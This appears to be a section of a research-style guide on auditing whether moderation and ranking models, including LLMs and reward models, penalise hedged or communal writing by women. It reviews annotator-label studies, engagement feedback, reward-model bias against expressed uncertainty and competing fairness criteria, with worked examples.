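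Two decades later the result for male audiences had reversed. Bongiorno, Bain and David (2014), in *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!*, had 167 people in Australia read a senator's speech calling for deep cuts in carbon emissions. The name on the speech was a man's or a woman's, and the style was assertive or tentative. Readers of both sexes agreed with the tentative woman less than the assertive one, and liked her less. They did not penalise the man for being tentative. A second experiment, in which 66 students listened to a speech about tuition fees, showed the same pattern.

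Two details limit what these experiments imply for posts. The tentative speech contained "um" and "ah" as well as "probably" and "I think", so some of the effect may come from hesitation, and few people type "um" in a serious post. The speakers were also politicians and student advocates, whom audiences expect to lead in a way they don't expect of someone recommending a bakery.

The experiments also show that hedging does not automatically make language warmer or more communal, although descriptions of women's style may group these features together. Readers of the senator's speech rated the tentative versions as slightly less friendly, sensitive and warm than the assertive ones, but the difference was only marginally significant.

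Across the two sets of experiments, the effect of a hedge depended on who was speaking, who was listening and, apparently, the decade. If readers respond to hedged posts from women as Bongiorno and colleagues' participants did, a ranking model trained on their reactions could learn to favour direct posts without being designed to. This would be most likely if the model also had access to the author's name or profile, because only women were penalised for hedging in these experiments.

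### Languages other than English

Most of this research concerns English, where grammar rarely shows the writer's gender. In several other languages, a hedge can show it. In Spanish, "I'm not sure" is *no estoy segura* if the writer is a woman and *no estoy seguro* if he is a man. Arabic makes a similar distinction between *muta'akkida* and *muta'akkid* ("sure"). If a model scores the two forms differently, the ending alone could be the cause, so a Spanish or Arabic test has to vary the hedge and the ending separately.

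Japanese links gender and hedging differently. The sentence ending *kashira*, roughly "I wonder", softens a claim and traditionally sounds feminine, while *kana* has much the same meaning but is gender-neutral. Adding *kashira* to a plain statement therefore makes it sound both more hedged and more feminine. However, such forms do not reliably identify women. The linguist Shigeko Okamoto found in the 1990s that young women in Tokyo mostly used neutral endings in casual conversation and avoided many of the forms that textbooks call feminine.

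Communal words are also hard to count with a translated English word list. Korean speakers say *uri*, "our", where English speakers say "my", as in *uri jip* for "my home", so a directly translated list would overcount communal language in Korean. In Spanish, the list would miss much communal language, because *podemos* means "we can" without a separate word for "we". Korean also requires writers to choose a level of politeness in the verb ending, so they can use grammar for some of what English writers do with hedges.

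No pooled estimate like Leaper and Robnett's seems to exist for any of these languages. Researchers in Algeria, Indonesia and Iran have reported more hedging by women, but among conference interpreters working between Chinese and English, men hedged more overall. Beliefs about style vary as well. Swedish trainee teachers tended to see forceful argument as masculine, while trainees in the Seychelles did not. Anyone studying posts in another language needs to measure the difference again, using a feature list written for it by native speakers.

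### Measuring style on one platform

The sample should include only posts that the chosen decision covers, which for a promotion filter means posts that recommend something. The investigator should sort these posts by topic and account type (private individuals, businesses, campaigners, paid creators), and draw enough from each combination to compare women with men within it. Rank or follower count can stand in for status. A few prolific accounts can dominate a sample, so it is safer to take one post per author or average each author's posts before comparing groups.

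Researchers should take authors' gender from what authors have stated about themselves, never from their wording. The sample should also include posts the platform has removed, because if a classifier deletes hedged posts, the surviving ones will understate how much people hedge. Platform staff can usually recover removed posts, but outside researchers can't. Posts that an LLM drafted or polished are also a problem, because their style is only partly the author's.

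The investigator next counts each type of hedge separately, because Arnell's totals hid opposite patterns for verbs and adverbs. Communal words and personal stories also get separate counts, and a person has to identify the stories. For each author, the investigator records hedges per 1,000 words and whether the post contains any hedge. The second measure is steadier for short posts, where one "perhaps" in twenty words becomes a rate of 50 per 1,000.

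Automatic counts of hedges contain many mistakes. "What kind of bread?" contains no hedge, although "kind of" is on every list, and "could" may refer to ability instead of doubt. Two people should read a few hundred of the matches without knowing who wrote them, and mark whether each one expresses doubt, politeness, an invitation to reply, sarcasm, or none of these. They should also read some posts in which the program found nothing, to see what the list misses. If the two readers often disagree about politeness and doubt, the platform's labellers probably would too.

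Comparing topics can change the conclusion completely. In this invented example, women and men hedge equally often on each topic.

| Topic | Share of posts that hedge, women and men alike | Women's posts | Men's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 40% | 500 | 250 |
| Product tips | 20% | 500 | 750 |
| Both topics together | – | 30% hedge | 25% hedge |

The overall difference of five points comes entirely from what people write about. A style penalty would still hurt women more in total, because more of their posts contain hedges. But it would be wrong to attribute this to women writing more tentatively, and the gap could close if either group posted about different topics. The investigator should report both comparisons.

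Detecting a small difference requires a large sample. An investigator needs about 1,250 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hedging rates of 30% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. Hedges may be much rarer. Van Koevering and Field found them in 5.1% and 2.1% of the full-sentence requests in two collections of messages to AI systems. If 6% of women's posts and 5% of men's contained a hedge, the investigator would need about 8,200 authors per group.

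The investigator should report the overlap between the groups as well as their averages, and explain how they calculated it. For d = 0.2, the measure that Leaper and Robnett use gives an overlap of 85%, while the area that the two bell curves share is 92%. Neither measure suits short posts well, because most contain no hedges and the counts don't form a bell curve. Comparing every woman in the sample with every man is simpler. If 30% of women's posts and 25% of men's contain a hedge, women's posts are 20% more likely to contain one. But in a random pair of one woman's post and one man's, only the woman's would contain a hedge 22.5% of the time, only the man's 17.5% of the time, and both or neither 60% of the time.

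## Finding where a penalty could enter a model

A model might penalise hedged or communal writing because the people who labelled its training posts disliked hedges, or because the platform used readers' clicks in place of labels. The training posts may also, by chance, have been unrepresentative. In an LLM, the penalty may come from the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

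Each source of a penalty needs a different repair. Hiring new annotators, for example, won't remove a penalty that comes from click data. Scores alone rarely reveal the source, so most of the checks require access to the labels or the training data.

### Annotators' norms

Suppose the rule for a quality filter requires "credible recommendations". If most annotators mark down "I think Fenn's might be the best bakery in Leeds" because the writer sounds unsure, the model learns to associate "I think" with low quality.

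No one seems to have measured this for hedges, but researchers have measured whether women and men label the same comments differently, beginning with Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) in *Like trainer, like bot?*. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. For each comment that both women and men had rated, the researchers drew ten ratings at random from the men, the women or a mixture, and averaged them. They then trained ten simple word-counting classifiers on each kind of label and tested all thirty on new comments, whose labels again came from men, women or both.

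Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, made a similar comparison with BERT and a larger version of the same data. The table gives the true positive rates from both studies.

| Study | Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | Men's | 0.42 | 0.46 |
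| Binns and colleagues | Women's | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Excell and Al Moubayed | Men's | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Excell and Al Moubayed | Women's | 0.80 | 0.85 |

In both studies, it mattered more who labelled the test comments than who labelled the training comments. Even classifiers trained on women's labels caught fewer of the comments that women found toxic. One likely reason is that women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, which makes their labels harder for any model to predict. (Binns and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Women scored 0.468 and men 0.494.)

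Binns and colleagues found a lower true positive rate for women's labels than for men's, which means that the classifiers missed more of what women found toxic. The true negative rates were similar, so the false positive rates were too. Yet the paper describes the result as "more false positives" on women's judgements, and says that the classifiers were more likely to flag speech that women did not find offensive. Anyone who cites the paper for that claim is relying on wording that its figures do not support.

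The two papers also draw opposite conclusions from almost the same gap. Binns and colleagues found that women's toxicity scores were 0.043 lower on average and concluded that women found the comments less toxic. Excell and Al Moubayed found a gap of 0.048 and concluded that women found them more toxic, because the dataset's scale runs from −2 ("very toxic") to 2 ("very healthy"), so a lower score means a more toxic comment. Their reading is probably correct, since they also report that women labelled slightly more comments toxic. Either way, the gap is tiny on a scale that spans four points.

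These classifiers are old, and neither study looked at who wrote the comments or in what style. But an auditor can copy the design of the 2017 experiment. Binns and colleagues say that gender will rarely be the most important way to group annotators. An auditor could instead separate annotators who mark down hedged posts from those who don't, train a classifier on each group's labels, and run both on the same matched pairs. If only the first classifier penalises hedges, the penalty comes from the labels.

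An auditor can also check the labels without training a model. The auditor gives matched pairs to new annotators under the original instructions, showing each person only one version of each pair. Suppose they flag 10% of the direct versions and 16% of the hedged ones. The labels then probably contain a penalty of about six percentage points. If they flag 10% of both and the model still flags 16% of the hedged versions, the model's penalty came from something other than the labels.

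#### Who is protected and who is penalised

Researchers have more recently studied annotators to find out whose standards moderation enforces. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed judgements by 16,221 US raters on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The ratings came from a survey that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) described in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Raters in that survey disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments.

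Chen and Lee found that women were slightly more likely than men to want a given comment removed, with predicted probabilities of 0.33 and 0.30 after controlling for age, education and politics. But women did not rate the comments as more toxic, so an auditor needs to know whether the annotators answered "is this toxic?" or "should this be removed?"

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 raters. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it and let that person's verdict decide. They measured how much of the toxicity that women or men perceived this would remove. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A pool with the age, education and gender profile of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, removed 15.0% of the toxicity men perceived and 12.1% of what women perceived. A pool that matched the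 US population removed 14.9% of what men perceived and 17.5% of what women perceived.

This is evidence about which readers moderation protects, not which writers it penalises. A mostly female team might remove more of the abuse aimed at library campaigners and still penalise the campaigners' own hedged posts. The measure also gives credit for removing toxicity but doesn't count acceptable comments that the team removes by mistake, so it can't be used to detect a false positive problem for any style.

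### Engagement as a measure of quality

Human labels are expensive, but a platform can record for free which posts people click, share or reply to. It can then train a model to predict those actions and treat the prediction as a quality score. It can use user reports in the same way to detect abuse. Kumar and colleagues describe an Instagram feature that asks people to reconsider a comment if it resembles comments that users have reported. The feature flagged only 27% of the comments that most of their raters considered toxic, so a model trained on user reports can differ greatly from one trained on annotators' labels.

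There seems to be no published test of whether training on engagement data makes a model penalise hedges, but it could happen as follows. Suppose 5% of readers reply to a direct post and 4% to a hedged one. A model trained to predict replies will rank the direct post higher. If the platform then shows the direct post to 10,000 people and the hedged one to 2,000, they receive 500 and 80 replies. The direct post's reply rate is only 1.25 times the hedged post's, but its total is 6.25 times as large. If engineers train the next version on total replies, it learns a much larger penalty than readers applied.

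The direction depends on the action. A model trained on replies might favour tag questions, while a model trained on clicks might not.

Training on engagement can also lower men's scores because of readers' attitudes to women. If readers penalise only women for hedging, as audiences did in the experiments by Bongiorno and colleagues, a model that sees only the text can't reproduce that distinction. It would learn an average penalty for hedges and apply it to everyone, which by the readers' own standard would be too harsh for men and too lenient for women.

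An auditor with inside access first finds out what the model predicts, then compares engagement per view, since totals include the effect of earlier ranking. Followers and topic also affect engagement, so the fairest comparison is to show the two versions of a matched pair to randomly chosen readers. If readers respond equally to both and the model still scores the direct one higher, readers' taste does not explain the penalty. Past ranking might, in which case the penalty should shrink when engineers retrain the model on posts shown in random order.

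### Chance associations between style and label

A model can learn a penalty even if every label is right. Suppose engineers train a spam filter on 1,000 spam posts and 1,000 acceptable ones. They collected much of the spam during one week, when a network of fake accounts was selling supplements with the opening "I think you'll love this". As a result, 300 of the spam posts contain "I think", compared with 100 of the acceptable posts. In this sample, a post with "I think" is spam 75% of the time, and any other post 44% of the time. The filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of spam, although spammers across the platform may use it no more than anyone else.

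The friendly style was a real clue in the earlier example of hidden advertising, but here the link is an accident of the sample, so removing it should make the filter more accurate on new posts.

A second experiment by Excell and Al Moubayed shows that a model can greatly exaggerate a small association. They trained BERT to guess, from a comment that someone had labelled toxic, whether the labeller was a woman or a man. Each sex had supplied half of the labels, but the model guessed "man" 67.7% of the time, mainly because it linked offensive words to male labellers. Yet the comments that men labelled toxic contained on average only 0.1 more offensive words than those that women labelled toxic. Most of the wrong guesses among the printed examples had a probability of only 0.53. A cutoff of 0.5 turns such a slight preference into a definite guess, so if the model slightly favours the same sex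 for most comments, its guesses become lopsided.

A small excess of hedges among flagged posts could grow in the same way, particularly if many posts score close to the threshold. The experiment doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that toxicity models rely too heavily on men's opinions, because a toxicity model doesn't have to predict who labelled a comment.

To test whether offensive words were responsible, Excell and Al Moubayed deleted them from the training comments and retrained the model. The imbalance fell by 55.5% on average. An auditor can do the same with hedges, but deleting words breaks sentences, and the retrained model's results varied more from run to run. In the spam example, it would be cleaner to leave out the supplement network's posts and retrain. An auditor who can't retrain the model can have people label a new random sample of posts and check whether hedges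 are still more common in spam. If they aren't, but the model still penalises hedges, the original sample is the likely cause.

### Preference training that rewards confidence

The routes so far could affect any classifier. LLMs bring another, because developers train them on human preferences before anyone uses them for moderation. People compare two answers to a question and choose the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual formula,

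P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of two points means 88%. Developers then adjust the LLM until its answers earn high scores. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model can learn to score hedges low and the LLM can learn to avoid them.

#### The early evidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a penalty on uncertainty in four datasets that developers had used to train a public reward model. Expressions of uncertainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). The paper concludes that human raters are biased against uncertainty, but these figures cannot establish that, because the chosen and rejected texts also differed in content. An answer that begins "I'm not sure" may be worse in other ways.

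The reward model preferred plain replies much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies, some of them hedged with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average and hedged ones −1.86. For a single pair with a gap that large, the formula predicts people would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time.

Raters may also have trouble judging content separately from manner. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors have relatively little influence on the single overall score people give an answer. The paper suggests that raters form a first impression, which then biases their judgement of specific errors.

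#### Recent reward models

The penalty persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions about maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Then they checked how often each model still scored the correct answer above a wrong one when only the correct answer was hedged.

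| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 |

Zhou and colleagues had tested the older model. It was close to guessing on these questions and had little accuracy to lose, so its smaller loss doesn't mean it is fairer to hedges. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time of the study, preferred a hedged correct answer to a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time in maths.

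Some preference for plain answers is reasonable, since a correct answer is more useful without a disclaimer. A wrong answer should score higher with a disclaimer than without one, but all five reward models usually scored the plain version higher there too. On one set of general-knowledge questions, however, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time, so a reward model does not have to penalise hedges everywhere.

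Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists confidence, length and flattery among the superficial features that reward models can favour. Its main results combine several of these features, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to hedging.

Developers sometimes penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, gives each caption a quota of words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "seems" that grows with caption length. Every hedge beyond the quota multiplies the reward by e^−0.1, or about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. This is sensible because a model could otherwise hedge everything to avoid being caught in errors. But a developer who reused such a rule in a model that scores people's posts would build in a style penalty, which an auditor could find by reading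 the code.

#### From reward models to moderation

None of these reward models moderates posts. An LLM that has learned to write without hedges might still judge other people's hedges fairly, so evidence about LLMs as judges is more relevant. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked five models, all now old, to mark answers to questions right or wrong against a reference answer. Adding expressions of uncertainty to correct answers by GPT-4 cut the accuracy of the small Llama-3-8B from 95.0% to 47.8%, but that of the larger Llama-3-70B only from 94.8% to 91.8%. There seems to be no similar test of the leading models of late 2026, where the effect may be even smaller.

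Human judges in that study did not mark hedged answers down, but the raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets apparently did, at least slightly. The difference may lie in the task. Someone checking an answer against a reference can ignore its tone, but confidence can sway someone choosing the "better" of two answers without a reference. If that is right, a moderation rule with a precise test ("does this post threaten someone?") should leave less room for a style penalty than a vague one ("is this post low quality?").

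An auditor can look for this route by running the same moderation prompt and matched pairs on an open-weight LLM before and after its preference training. A penalty that appears only afterwards probably comes from that stage, provided the developer did not add other training at the same time. Zhou and colleagues compared models' writing in this way and found that the untuned models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the preference-trained versions did the reverse. No one seems to have made this comparison for moderation. The auditor usually can't get the earlier version of a commercial model, but can still rewrite the rule more precisely and run the pairs again.

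### What models learn about gendered style

LLMs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of gendered rhetorical norms. One explanation for a penalty is based on the premise that models are "trained without gendered rhetorical norms", which is false for LLMs. According to this explanation, models therefore treat a direct, masculine style as the default and anything else as a fault.

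Pauli and colleagues found that language models wrote communal messages to women and agentic messages to men. In Llama 3.3's messages inviting a brother or a sister to learn a language together, the brother's version said a new language could be "a game-changer" for their careers, while the sister's said it would mean quality time together. GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features, in both orders. The gap between messages to women and men was larger in GPT-5 than in the earlier GPT-4.1, so newer models are not necessarily freer of these gender norms.

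The 19 features don't include hedging, and the study did not test how models score women's writing. It does suggest that an LLM can recognise communal language when asked to, since GPT-4o made the comparisons. But a model could correctly label a post "communal" and still give it a lower credibility score because of that style.

For hedges, then, whether a model treats a particular hedge as politeness or as doubt matters more than whether it has absorbed the norm. Hedges in human writing can express either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model trained on Classical Chinese, in which officials often begin an answer with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed reply. The model used more expressions of uncertainty on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), the reverse of what real doubt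 would produce, so it seems to have learned the phrases as politeness. The paper calls this result suggestive because the seven measurements came from successive stages of one training run.

A model trained mostly on modern English might make the opposite mistake and read politeness as doubt. An auditor can test for this by comparing a doubtful hedge, such as "I think they close at four", with a tactful one, such as "I think you may have the wrong bakery". If the model marks both down equally, it is probably reacting to the words "I think". If it marks down only the doubtful one, it is distinguishing doubt from tact, and whether the lower score is a fault depends on the rule being enforced. The writer's certainty may be relevant to filtering unreliable health advice, but it is irrelevant to filtering abuse.

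The auditor can also ask the LLM how certain the writer sounds. If it rates the tactful writer as confident but still lowers the post's score, it is probably not misreading tact as doubt, and the auditor should recheck the labels and the reward. The answer is only a clue, because an LLM's description of a text may not match what drives its score.

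## Choosing a fairness criterion before testing

Whether a classifier treats women unfairly depends on what the investigator compares. Suppose women and men each write 1,000 posts, and 100 of the women's posts and 200 of the men's break a rule. For both groups, the classifier catches 80% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 200 |
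| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 45 | 40 |
| Flag rate (share of all posts flagged) | 12.5% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 64% | 80% |

The table shows that the platform flags men's posts 60% more often than women's, which suggests bias against men. It also shows that 36% of the flags on women's posts are mistakes, compared with 20% for men, which suggests bias against women. Yet the platform's error rates are identical for both groups, which suggests no bias. Anyone who picks a fairness criterion after seeing the table can therefore reach the conclusion they prefer.

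Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, showed this on real data. They trained a simple model to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared black and white people on 12 fairness measures. Four measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against black people. They recommend choosing and justifying the measure in advance, ideally in a public registration.

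The investigator should also decide in advance which features to test. Meding and Hagendorff found a 12-point racial gap in true positive rates that was statistically significant on its own, but not after they corrected for the 134 attributes they could have tested. Someone who tests twenty hedges at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the model penalises none of them.

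### Comparing women's posts with men's

In the formulas below, F means the model flags a post, and V means the post breaks the rule. P(F | V, women) is the share of women's rule-breaking posts that the model flags.

#### Equal flag rates

P(F | women) = P(F | men)

Researchers usually call this criterion statistical parity. It is useful in moderation because it doesn't depend on labels. If annotators wrongly marked hedged posts as violations, error rates calculated from their labels would hide the problem, but flag rates would not.

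However, the criterion ignores how often each group breaks the rule. To raise the women's flag rate to 20%, the platform in the example would have to flag 75 more of their posts. Only 20 of the women's unflagged posts break the rule, so at least 55 of the new flags would be mistakes, and the women's false positive rate would rise from 5% to at least 11%. In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook rejected equal flag rates as a criterion for removing bullying posts because groups may bully at different rates. An unequal flag rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish bias.

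#### Equal error rates

P(F | not V, women) = P(F | not V, men)

P(not F | V, women) = P(not F | V, men)

The first line requires equal false positive rates, and the second requires equal false negative rates. The argument for the first is that a wrong flag harms someone who followed the rules. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) chose it for this reason in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, which examined a Google classifier that detects violations of a product policy. The false positive rates for two unnamed groups of users were 5.3 and 2.18 times those of everyone else.

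Bakalar and colleagues object that harmless posts distort the false positive rate. No moderation system would remove "Happy birthday!", but such posts still count as acceptable posts left up. If the women in the example wrote 900 more birthday greetings, their false positive rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, even though the model treated all their other posts as before. Harassers could exploit a requirement of equal false negative rates in a similar way. If they posted many obvious insults that the model easily catches, their group's rate of missed abuse would fall, and the platform would have to leave up more of the group's subtler abuse to keep the rates equal.

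Equalising error rates can also require different standards of evidence for different groups. If missing a violation is c times as harmful as wrongly flagging an acceptable post, a platform minimises total harm by acting whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 1/(1 + c). If a wrong flag is ten times as harmful as a miss, c is 0.1 and the platform should act above 91%. This threshold doesn't depend on how often a group breaks the rule. Bakalar and colleagues therefore recommend using the same threshold for everyone, unless the platform has decided that errors harm some groups more. Equalising error rates would usually mean more leniency towards the group that breaks the rule more often, which in the example is men.

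Beutel and colleagues dealt with the uneven mix of posts by comparing false positive rates only among similar posts, a criterion they call conditional equality. They sorted posts by their average rating from several human reviewers. One group had more posts close to the policy's limit, which explained part of its higher error rate.

Matching posts on human ratings could hide a classifier's bias against hedging. If reviewers dislike hedges, they will rate an innocent hedged post too harshly, and the investigator will then compare it with direct posts that really are closer to breaking the rule. Matching posts by topic and length would avoid this.

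#### Predictive parity

P(V | F, women) = P(V | F, men)

The equal-precision criterion requires that flagged posts by women and by men be equally likely to break the rules. This matters when human reviewers act on flags. If they trust all flags equally but those on women's posts are wrong more often, they will probably uphold more mistaken flags against women.

A platform usually can't have both equal precision and equal error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that holds for any classifier:

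false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Here p is the share of a group's posts that break the rule. For the women in the example, the false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8, or 5%. For the men it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, also 5%. If p differs between groups and precision does not, at least one of the error rates must differ. Suppose the platform raised precision for women to 80%, the same as for men, and still caught 80% of their violations. The women's false positive rate would fall to 2.2%, less than half the men's. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes this compromise, in which true positive rates and precision are equal across groups and false positive rates are not.

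Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score's precision was similar for both groups, but black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Journalists at ProPublica called the score biased because of this difference in error rates, while its maker defended it by citing the similar precision.

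Predictive parity can also be easy to satisfy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites research in which ordinary training, with no attempt at fairness, satisfies sufficiency, the family of criteria that includes predictive parity. Like equal error rates, predictive parity depends on the labels.

The conflict between precision and error rates would disappear if women and men broke the rule equally often. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show how an institution could equalise compliance by setting different penalties for each group. On a platform, that might mean suspending men for longer than women for the same offence. Penn and Patty present such a policy as a different kind of unequal treatment and don't recommend it.

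The purpose of the decision can help an investigator choose a criterion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a mistake confines someone who would not have offended. Automatic removal is more like detention, though much less severe, so the false positive rate suits the claim about hedged persuasion best of these group measures.

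### Why LinkedIn chose predictive parity

Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, apply predictive parity wherever a model allocates scarce opportunities. This includes the feed, where the model should treat the people who create posts equally. Their formula is

Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

which means that among posts with the same score Ŷ, the outcome Y doesn't depend on the author's group A. Chouldechova calls this calibration and uses "predictive parity" only for the posts above a threshold. A score can meet LinkedIn's definition and fail Chouldechova's, because one group's flagged posts may sit just above the threshold while the other's score much higher.

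LinkedIn's main reason was to separate equal treatment from equal outcomes. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that model engineers don't know enough about the product's social context to decide how far to compensate for inequality. The model should therefore predict equally well for everyone, and product teams should address unequal outcomes by other means, such as telling recruiters when women are under-represented in a search.

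The paper concedes that this can preserve the status quo and calls it a "conscious choice". For example, a model may give low scores to members of a group that has rarely used the site, so no one finds out whether other users would have welcomed them. As a remedy, the paper suggests setting aside some sessions, perhaps 5%, to show users the people whom the model can't yet score accurately.

Testing for predictive parity can reveal a real disadvantage. In LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature, which recommends profiles, women went on to form more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women.

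The criterion works less well for hedging in the feed. In the earlier example, 5% of readers reply to direct posts and 4% to hedged ones. If the model predicts both rates perfectly, women's and men's posts with the same score get the same reply rate, so LinkedIn's criterion is met, but every hedged post ranks below every direct one. Predictive parity uses readers' reactions as the correct answer, so it can't show whether those reactions are fair to a style. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also note that text-based moderation may need a different definition of equal treatment.

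### Requiring the same decision for both styles

An investigator can avoid comparing groups altogether and compare two ways of saying the same thing. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this with words for social groups. A baseline model put the probability that "Some people are gay" is toxic at 98%, but gave "Some people are straight" only 2%. Their criterion requires

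|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for each original text x and altered text x′, where f is the model's score and ε is a small tolerance. If x is instead the direct version of a post and x′ the hedged version, the formula expresses style invariance. For a system with a threshold, the investigator can require the same decision instead of nearly the same score.

Style invariance directly tests whether a classifier penalises hedged persuasion. Testers need to agree only that the two texts have the same content and deserve the same verdict. They don't need to know the author's gender or the correct label. Because the criterion applies regardless of gender, it also protects men who hedge.

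But a model that flags every post, or none, would pass this kind of test, so the investigator has to check accuracy separately. Garg and colleagues also point out that a model can pass the test and completely fail to equalise error rates, or equalise them and completely fail the test. For example, a filter that ignores style but often mistakes posts about breastfeeding for nudity would probably flag more of women's acceptable posts than of men's.

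#### How a large penalty becomes a small gap

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of acceptable posts that contain hedges and 4% of those that don't. Half of women's acceptable posts and 40% of men's contain hedges. The false positive rates are

women: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7.0%

men: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4% = 6.4%

The style penalty is 6 percentage points, but the group gap is only 0.6. To see why, let a be the false positive rate for unhedged posts, s the style penalty and h the share of a group's acceptable posts that contain hedges. The group's false positive rate is

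(1 − h) × a + h × (a + s) = a + hs

Subtracting the men's rate from the women's cancels *a* and gives the rule stated earlier. The group gap equals the difference in the share of posts that contain hedges times the style penalty, which here is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points. The gap can equal the full penalty only if all of women's posts contain hedges and none of men's do.

The small gap between women and men can hide many mistakes. If each group writes a million acceptable posts, the filter wrongly flags 70,000 of the women's and 64,000 of the men's, a difference of 6,000. But 900,000 of the two million posts contain hedges, and if hedging causes their higher error rate, the filter wrongly flags 54,000 of them because of it.

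This rule assumes that a and s are the same for women and men. If they aren't, the gap is

(a for women − a for men) + (hs for women − hs for men)

An investigator can use the simpler rule as a check. If the measured gap between groups is much larger than expected from the hedging penalty and the difference in how often women and men hedge, another factor, such as topic or some other proxy for gender, probably also disadvantages women.

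### Equal groups with unequal styles

A platform could close the 0.6-point gap by applying a slightly more lenient threshold to women, but women who hedge would still be wrongly flagged more often than women who don't.

*Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem in models that predict people's occupations. The study used 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed. A separate model estimated how much each biography read like a woman's. Among women, the occupation models favoured those whose biographies read more like men's, and this tendency was stronger in occupations with a larger share of men.

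Setting a separate threshold for each gender eliminated the gap in true positive rates but left the tendency unchanged. Its strength, measured as a correlation across occupations, was 0.80 and 0.85 in two simpler kinds of model and 0.46 in BERT. The tendency remained because separate thresholds move the cutoff for each group without changing the order of scores within it, and the same would happen with hedged posts.

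Some of the effect may be legitimate, since a word can be typical of men's biographies and also relevant to the job. When Cheng and colleagues measured gendered style using only words irrelevant to the occupation, the correlations fell to 0.52 and 0.60 in the simpler models with adjusted thresholds, and to about zero in BERT. The evidence of an unjustified preference is therefore much stronger for the simpler models. The researchers studied biographies rather than moderation, and did not measure hedges separately.

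Methods that intervene during training had mixed results. One trains the model so that a second model can't recover gender from its predictions. It reduced the correlation to 0.41 and 0.55 in the simpler models but left larger gaps in true positive rates than several other methods. An investigator has to measure both the group gap and the style penalty, because a fix for one may not improve the other.

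### When a rule may take style into account

Style invariance is a fair requirement only if both versions of a text deserve the same verdict under the moderation rule. Garg and colleagues call pairs that deserve different verdicts asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a toxicity model should not have to score them equally.

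Hedged texts raise the same difficulty. Under a rule against false medical claims, "This tea cures migraines" is a clear violation. "I think this tea helps my migraines" reports one person's experience, and a reviewer might reasonably allow it. The hedge justifies a lower score here, but never a higher one. For such rules the investigator can use a one-sided criterion:

f(hedged) ≤ f(direct) + ε

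The hedged version may then score better than the direct one but not noticeably worse.

Some rules could justify ranking hedged statements lower. For example, a platform that promotes reliable safety advice might rank "I think the gas is off at the mains" below a definite answer, but it should be able to point to the part of its rule that makes certainty relevant.

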